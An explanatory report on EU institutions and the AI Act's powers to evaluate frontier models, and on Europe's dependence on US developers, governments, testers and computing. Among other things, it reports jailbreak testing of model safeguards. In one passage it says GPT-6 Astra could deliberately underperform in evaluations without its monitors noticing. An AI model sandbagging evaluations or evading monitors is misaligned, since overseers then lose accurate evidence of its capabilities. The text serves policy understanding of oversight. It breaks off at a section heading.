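# European AI safety institutions and whether they can assess frontier models without US cooperation

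## What does assessing a frontier model involve, and where could Europe need the United States?

The European Union has a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office regulates the most capable models. American companies build most of those models. Whether European authorities can judge for themselves how dangerous a model is therefore depends partly on people outside Europe: the companies that hold the models, the US government, the specialists who can test them, and the owners of the computers that run them.

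A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses almost the same definition and explicitly includes models still under development. As of December 2026, the newest are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all released between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That list has one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and no European ones. None of these models is open-weight, so nobody outside the companies can download them and run them on their own machines.

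Money and computing power explain much of the American lead. The European Commission estimates that Europe's own frontier models would require hundreds of billions of euros in investment, only part of which could come from public funds. It also expects open-weight models to keep narrowing the gap.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models, and some also let independent organisations, called external evaluators, test them. One of the best-documented external evaluators is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. The outline below largely follows the institute's early description of its method, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

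Evaluators start by choosing a risk, since nobody can test a model for danger in general. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. For each risk, evaluators work out a path from a capability to a harm, for example from skill at coding to an attack on a power grid, and design the test around it. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should be ones an inexperienced person would write. Working out these paths in detail often takes highly sensitive information about who might attack and how, which is one reason governments do some of the testing themselves.

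The evaluator then has to obtain the right version of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has approved. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a weaker model often answers instead, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A tester with an ordinary subscription who asks Fable 5.2 to break into a practice network may therefore end up measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic's comparison table gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos but not for Fable.

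Evaluators therefore ask for a version without safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to provide one. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

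Timing also matters because a test before release can still change the developer's decision. Testers who have to wait for the release get the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide the upper limit of its abilities and whose usage caps may allow too few runs for sound statistics. Testing after release is still useful for capturing later updates and new tools, and for providing a baseline for the next model. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. However, they add that a model can change so much during a long test that the company releases something different from what the evaluators saw.

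The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Evaluators try better prompts, give the model a command line or internet access, let it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that equates the gains to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Evaluators who skip this step will underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. They can avoid this by keeping separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

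Some tests take far more work than others. The least laborious use software to put large sets of questions to the model and a second model to grade the answers. In agent tests, the model has to complete a long task alone, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. Experts may also spend days probing the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute estimated that an automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most thorough round takes several weeks. Those estimates exclude the time needed to build the tests, which took the institute thousands of hours.

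UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of what an assessment produces. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts at a 32-step attack. No model had completed that simulation before. However, the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended target.

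Evaluators need to test safeguards separately, by trying to get the version of the model that the public will use to give help it is supposed to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current flagship, describes rounds of internal and external "jailbreak" testing, in which people and automated attackers look for prompts that get past the refusals. It also describes repeat tests with jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds. A very capable model may be fit for release if its safeguards withstand these tests, so a capability score alone is little basis for deciding whether to release it.

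Assessors then have to compare the results with a threshold, a level of capability declared in advance to be a cause for action. OpenAI calls its highest level in cybersecurity "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach that level, which OpenAI says means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI wrote this threshold and applied it to its own product. It also reported that in adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, which makes a score below a threshold weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. OpenAI had largely told the model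 to evade monitoring in these tests, so they don't show whether it would do so unprompted.

Finally, the evaluators report their findings to the developer, a government or the public, but they do not certify the model. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for a test to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and described testing as a "snapshot" of capabilities and vulnerabilities. For Europe, who receives the report matters nearly as much as what it contains. Under the Code of Practice, providers give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, so the office can learn from a test without having had access to the model.

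### Levels of access

How far an evaluator can get in these steps depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or change the model's internal parts, such as its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers computed as the network runs). Charnock and colleagues place grey-box access between the two. For example, the evaluator may be able to see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or train the model further on their own data. Deeper access generally allows firmer conclusions, but it also increases the damage that a leak or a dishonest evaluator could do. A developer can provide white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights by letting the evaluator work through an interface to its servers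 or on its premises.

Researchers classify access to models in different ways. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as a form of black-box access, because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with source code, training data, logs and internal documents. Readers therefore learn little from a report that an authority "has access" to a model unless they also know which version it can test, how deep the access goes, what information comes with it and how much time it has.

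Regulators tend to start with limited access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, gives the external regulator as its typical example of a black-box investigator, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get further access. A legal power to demand that cooperation, such as the AI Act provides, changes the regulator's bargaining position, but the model remains in the holder's hands.

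### Evaluating, enforcing and defending

News reports about Europe and frontier models tend to run together three activities that have different purposes and call for different access.

Evaluating a model's risks means asking what harm it could do and whether the developer's precautions work. Any competent body with sufficient access can do this, and its findings are not legally binding. The European Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity of this kind in 2027, and has said that this capacity will not certify compliance with the law.

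The AI Office enforces the law and has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. It checks whether providers have met their obligations, in particular the extra duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and security for what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The office may run or commission evaluations, but much of the work is reading documents. A provider that never carried out a required risk assessment would be in breach regardless of what its model can do.

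Banks, hospitals and government departments also want to use strong models for cyber defence, to find the holes in their systems before attackers do, and they want to know how well the models do this. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are to set up a secure platform for testing such uses, with a target date of the end of 2026. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. The Commission says the platform is not meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act, which requires different skills and resources.

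The distinction matters in practice because developers often release models with strong cyber abilities through structured access, meaning only to selected users under conditions. OpenAI, for example, planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. A European agency could join such a programme and receive a working product for defensive use, but still lack the helpful-only version, the internal test results and the weeks that a risk evaluation takes. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a Commission spokesperson named ENISA, the AI Office and the department DG Connect as possible recipients, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The access would have served a different purpose at each of them.

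### Four kinds of dependence on the United States

"US cooperation" can likewise mean several things, and Europe may have one of them while it lacks another. Four are worth keeping apart.

Europe first needs the consent of American companies, because they hold the models. OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, and a Commission spokesperson would not speculate on whether access would follow, The Decoder reported. The two companies were subject to the same European law but had taken different positions, so the Commission's prospects of access differed.

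A company willing to give access may also need the US government to permit it, or at least not to block it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The US government pulled the model three days later, according to *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) also attributes the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models to government directives. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, but a European evaluator testing it through a normal customer account would presumably have lost access mid-test. The Commission's planned guidance on structured access is to include contingency measures for such cases, where a provider or a "third-country authority" restricts or withdraws access.

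The next kind is help from American or British testers, including UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body. British help belongs here because UK AISI can test unreleased and restricted models only if American developers let it, and because the EU has no authority over UK AISI. The Decoder described UK AISI as the only authority in Europe that had been able to test Mythos Preview directly. EU officials who wanted independent evidence of the model's cyber abilities had to rely on what the British chose to publish or share. The European Commission concedes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU.

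The last dependence is on American computing. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to developers on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Europeans who design, pay for and run their own test still send its questions to a service under American control. If a developer handed over a model's weights, or the model were open-weight, the evaluators would need enough suitable hardware of their own to run it and the simulated networks and other test environments around it. The European Commission warns that without computing power, models and data infrastructure, Europe will remain a user of frontier systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

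## Which European bodies are responsible for frontier models?

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is the trained network itself, such as the one behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI system, as the Act uses the term, is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Member states remain responsible for national security, which the Act does not cover.

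### How the Commission and the member states divide the work

Only the Commission has power over models under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and confirms in its preamble that the Commission has "exclusive competence" in this area. A German or Spanish authority therefore cannot open its own case under the Act against OpenAI over the model GPT-6.2 Astra.

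Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority to oversee AI systems. Authorities of this type also check whether machines or toys on sale comply with EU law. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, the national authority oversees the tool and the Commission oversees the model.

Responsibility is harder to divide when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Omnibus rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act for such cases. The AI Office now has sole charge of a system if the same provider, or two providers in the same corporate group, developed the system and its model. Previously the article covered only the single provider. The office also has sole charge of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

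National authorities supervise some AI systems even if the model's developer also made the system. These include AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If an American developer sold a power-grid control system built on its own model, a national authority would supervise the control system and the Commission would supervise the model. National authorities also supervise organisations that only use a developer's product, such as a hospital that misuses a chatbot, even though the Commission supervises the chatbot's maker.

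National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system in its charge. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and give sound reasons for suspecting an infringement. The AI Office then has at most four months to reply that it will use its powers or to explain why it won't. National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections on their territory, and the AI Office must notify them before it takes a system off their market.

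### The AI Office and its advisers

The AI Office is not legally separate from the Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats references to the office as references to the Commission. Unlike a central bank or a data protection authority, the office isn't an independent regulator. The Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington, would decide any fine against a model developer. This allows political influence over enforcement that a separate agency might have prevented.

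When the Commission organised the office in 2024, it assigned a unit called AI Safety to identify the systemic risks of the most capable models and work out how to test for them. The office as a whole has a much wider remit, from copyright to support for European AI companies. Its first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, also covered more than safety. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

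Member states are represented on the AI Board, which has one member from each country and is chaired by one of them. The AI Office attends without a vote and runs the secretariat. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations, including on the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, but it has no power over developers. Industry, civil society and academia are represented on the Advisory Forum, which is required to meet only twice a year.

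ENISA, which has existed since 2004 and has its own cybersecurity mandate, holds a permanent seat on the AI Act's advisory forum, but the Act's governance chapter gives it no other role. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reports that ENISA was testing the two American models as part of the Act's enforcement. ENISA may well have been testing them, but the link to enforcement is doubtful. The Commission and the experts it appoints are responsible for evaluating a model's compliance, so tests by ENISA would more plausibly belong to its cybersecurity work.

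The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. It has no powers over companies. Under the AI Act, it provides technical support and runs the Scientific Panel's secretariat together with the AI Office.

### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them and which ones to classify as posing systemic risk. The Commission appointed its 60 members, the legal maximum, on 1 June 2026 (Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms.

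*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the panel's rules. Members act in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths of members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

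The European Commission's published list has 49 members from those countries and 11 from elsewhere. The 11 include two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians, one of whom is Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who leads the International AI Safety Report. Europe can therefore draw on some foreign expertise without relying on any foreign government, though most members have full careers in universities or research organisations. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The Commission formally appoints them on the panel's recommendation.

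The scientific panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists two grounds for an alert. The panel may have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The second ground is useful if a developer has not declared a model that should be under the stricter rules.

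An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to take measures, such as demanding information from the developer, evaluating the model or requesting corrective action. It can ask for further information at any time before it decides. It must inform the AI Board before it launches any measure, but it can also close the alert without taking any.

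The panel has few ways to gather evidence without the Commission's help. If it needs documents from a developer, the member in charge of the task (the rapporteur) can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. At least a third of the panel's 60 members must authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and may refuse it within two weeks. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the documents, and only for a limited time.

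Members can also start work on an alert on their own initiative, and any three of them can ask the chair for a hearing with outside parties. But the rules provide pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an alert it did not request would probably rest on published evidence and unpaid work.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. It also discussed "monitorability", meaning how far people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, records the meeting but gives no conclusions and mentions no qualified alert.

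National authorities may also ask the panel to help with their own enforcement work. Requests go through the AI Office, which checks whether the help is necessary and whether the experts have time. The authorities may have to pay for it.

### National institutes and regulators

France was early among the member states in setting up an institute for this field. It launched INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. INESIA is an arrangement without legal personality under which four existing public bodies work together: ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the research institute for digital science; LNE, the national testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Two government departments steer it, one responsible for business and the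 other for defence and national security.

INESIA supports regulators but is not one itself. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes the eleven projects INESIA plans for 2026 and 2027. One is to provide evaluation tools to the at least 16 national regulators that France has chosen to enforce the AI Act. Another, led by ANSSI, develops security tests for products that contain AI, including penetration tests that outside auditors would carry out.

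The INESIA projects most relevant to frontier models deal with systemic risks and AI agents. They are meant to provide an alternative to developers' own analyses, because outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers tell them about the most serious risks, such as offensive cyber operations and biological weapons. INESIA's members intend to identify the most relevant research, assess methods of reducing risk and assemble test data. This preparatory work does not depend on developers providing unreleased models.

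The members do have experience evaluating AI. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics. Most of that experience comes from an earlier kind of AI, and testing whether a model can take over a company network requires different skills. Inria has added a 13.5 million euro research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

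Germany followed in 2026, when its National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June to create an AI safety institute. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, and it will be based in Berlin for the first phase. Germany's cybersecurity authority, the BSI, had led the government's work on AI security until 2026, and the government had initially received no access to Claude Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

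*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the new German institute (DE-AISI). The institute starts as a "virtual" body that draws on staff and expertise at two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), a regulator whose remit includes telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. The government says the institute will not regulate, and it has not decided on a permanent legal form. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, because a company could more easily pay specialists above civil-service rates and move money between years.

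The scope of the German institute is also unsettled. The council's decision seems to focus mainly on cybersecurity, whereas the digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity. Proposals in the German debate would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. Pralle and colleagues warn that this uncertainty is a problem, because a developer deciding whether to show the institute an unreleased model will want to know whether it is dealing with scientists or a future regulator.

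Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, AESIA, is primarily a regulator. It is a state agency whose statute the government approved in 2023. Its tasks include inspection and sanctions, so it can compel companies in a way that the French and German institutes cannot. But like every national authority, it has no powers under the AI Act over general-purpose models, only over AI systems that are not reserved for the AI Office.

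| Body | Legal form and origin | Role for frontier models | Can it compel a model developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission, created in January 2024 | Supervises general-purpose models and most systems that developers build on their own models | Yes, with the Commission's powers, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Board | One representative per member state, under the AI Act | Advises, and gives opinions on qualified alerts | No |
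| Scientific Panel | Up to 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026 | Advises on evaluation and classification, issues qualified alerts | No, but it can ask the AI Office to do so |
| ENISA | EU agency, founded in 2004 | Cybersecurity expertise, seat in the Advisory Forum | Not under the AI Act |
| Joint Research Centre | The Commission's science service | Technical support, joint secretariat of the panel | No |
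| INESIA (France) | Four public bodies without a joint legal personality, launched in January 2025 | Evaluation methods, support for regulators | No |
| DE-AISI (Germany) | Virtual body built on BSI and BNetzA, announced in August 2026, permanent form undecided | Assesses capabilities and risks for the federal government | No |
| AESIA (Spain) | State agency, statute of 2023 | Supervises AI systems in Spain | Only over systems within its remit, not over models |

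### What the national-security exclusion changes

Article 2 of the AI Act leaves responsibility for national security with the member states, whatever kind of body they entrust with it. It also exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A commercial product therefore remains subject to the Act even if its developer also sells it to an army.

Because of this exclusion, France or Germany can set up a body to study how a model threatens its own security without EU permission. They have good reason to do so because, as Pralle and colleagues point out, the Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely through it, not by how exposed a single country is. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) attributes much of the public attention to the German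 institute to a narrower worry, that attackers might use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. The Commission has no particular duty to assess that risk for Germany.

The exclusion leaves room for national action, but it gives a security institute no right to information from a company. The institute also cannot count on seeing what the AI Office collects when it investigates a developer's systems, because the office may use that information only for the purposes of the AI Act.

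### Asking for a model and demanding one

The German institute could ask Anthropic for several weeks of access to a version of Mythos 5.2 that has no safeguards, but it has no legal power to require Anthropic to provide it.

Germany has made BNetzA, one of the two authorities behind the institute, its central authority for the AI Act, which gives it enforcement powers. Those powers would help little here, because they don't cover the model, and most products that Anthropic itself builds on the model fall to the AI Office. BNetzA could send the office a reasoned request about such a product, but it would need to suspect an infringement, not just want to know how dangerous the model is for Germany. Pralle and colleagues describe another route, by which BNetzA asks the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider. BNetzA would have to show that this was necessary and proportionate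 for its own market surveillance work. On either route, the Commission decides whether to act and obtains the information itself.

The second route also creates a difficulty for the institute, because a developer may fear that BNetzA will learn what it shows the testers in confidence and use it to prompt a case in Brussels. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might share only general findings with BNetzA and the BSI, and nothing confidential about a particular developer. German interest groups want a clear separation for the same reason. However, the authorities with legal powers would then learn less from the body with the best technical knowledge. The separation would also be hard to maintain while the institute consists largely of those same authorities.

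An institute that can't compel developers to cooperate has to offer them something in return. Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, argued in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that evaluation will remain a utopia unless developers share certain information, such as model weights. He proposes that public researchers build their own test suites, good enough that developers will want the results. This could plausibly win cooperation, but developers could still withdraw when the results become unwelcome.

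A member state could try to go further by passing its own law requiring developers to give access on national-security grounds, since the AI Act leaves national security to the states. Such a law would be harder to apply to a company whose staff and servers are in the United States. Neither France nor Germany has given its institute this power. Pralle and colleagues conclude that, until the German institute has built its own capacity, Germany will depend substantially on what partner institutions abroad are willing to share.

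## What can the Commission legally demand from a developer?

Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents, open a model for testing and reduce a risk, whereas the German institute can only ask. The Commission can ultimately take the model off the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Each power has its own conditions, and all of them depend on the developer preferring cooperation to the penalty.

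### Which models fall under the strictest rules

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from models with an equivalent impact. Its *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's wording as amended in July 2026, gives two ways for a model to be classified as a model with systemic risk. The model may have "high-impact capabilities" according to technical tools such as benchmarks. Otherwise the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for designation include the model's size, its training data and its number of business users in the EU.

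In practice, whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk depends mostly on the computing power used to train it, because the Act presumes such risk above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The European Commission starts to count a model that generates language as general-purpose at 10<sup>23</sup>, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models between the two thresholds normally have only the basic duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

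Developers must report their own models within two weeks of a model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to *Art. 52 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article. A company that has planned and paid for a large training run usually knows its total compute in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk. It must also publish a list of these models, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

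A developer can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no such risk despite the computing power used. This would be hard to argue for a model that can take over a simulated company network.

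The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can do so without a new law, and said on its website in May 2026 that the figure was under review. A low threshold still covers frontier models, which use the most computing power, but it also adds less capable models to the list that the AI Office has to supervise. Designation is meant for dangerous models that fall below the threshold because they were trained with unusually little computing power.

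### What Article 55 requires

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

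Article 55 places these duties on the developer. It does not require the developer to let an outsider test the model, and it does not specify which tests are state of the art. Until a harmonised European standard exists, a developer can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

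A standard would give the developer a legal presumption of conformity on the points it covers, but the Code offers less. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can therefore follow every measure in the Code and still face questions from the AI Office.

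### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code turns the broad duties of Article 55 into a timetable. A signatory writes a framework that describes how it assesses risks, which risks it will accept and what precautions it will take at each level. It must complete the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy. For a developer's first such model, the office should have the framework about a week before release, without using any formal power.

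Before release, the signatory also carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or gaining a new group of users. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the signatory must submit a Model Report covering external evaluations, among other things, before release.

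Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to their own tests (quoted in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). A signatory can skip outside testing in two cases: if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it could not find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

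The second exemption could matter a lot in a field with few qualified testers. Measure 7.4 limits it somewhat by requiring a signatory that used no external evaluator to justify this in its Model Report. A signatory that did use one includes any available reports, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office can therefore see whether a developer looked for evaluators, but may not see everything they found.

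Under the Code, evaluators should get extensive access to a model. The Future of Life Institute lists the model's activations, its gradients (which show how changes to the weights would affect the output), the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text, and its written chain of reasoning. It also lists the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, which are close to helpful-only models. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

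The developer, however, chooses the evaluator, and these criteria don't require a European one. It can pick a British or American organisation it already works with and so meet the Code's standard in full without any European body examining the model.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

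Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). He has a point about external evaluation, which Article 55 does not mention. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has not promised to bring in outside testers.

Signing the Code has advantages beyond clarity. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

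### Requests for information

The AI Office prefers to begin with talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where talks are not enough. The office had already held such talks for a year before August 2026, while developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

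The formal process starts with a request for information under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act obliges developers to draw up and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. That would plausibly include internal test results, records of how the company decided to release a model, and any reports it has from external evaluators. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

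The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, asks for access to a model or demands corrective measures. Before requesting access, the office can use the dialogue to ask about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. Because the dialogue is optional for the office, a developer can't insist on one to gain time.

The main limit on Article 91 is that the Commission may use it only to check compliance or to help the Scientific Panel with its tasks. The Commission first used the article in August 2026.

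Documents also reflect the developer's choices about what to test and how to score it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra. In some capability tests, when the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another developer might count refusals as failures and report a lower capability for an equally dangerous model. The Code requires developers to justify some of these choices, but Martino Lena argues that it leaves them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

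### When the AI Office can test a model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluations in two situations, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The office may evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to tell whether the developer meets its obligations. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert.

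The risk ground is more useful for assessing frontier models. It applies only to models with systemic risk, but the office does not have to suspect a breach or send a request for information first. If a new model seemed unusually good at finding security flaws, the office could investigate even if the developer's paperwork was in order.

The office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model on either ground. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but representatives of all 27 member states will hear of the plan, so the office could hardly keep it completely secret from the developer.

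An evaluation doesn't always need special access. The Act says the Commission "may" request access to the model, so the office could start evaluating a publicly available model with an ordinary subscription, despite the limits of the commercial product. For a restricted model such as Mythos 5.2, it would need the developer to grant access.

### How deep the access can go

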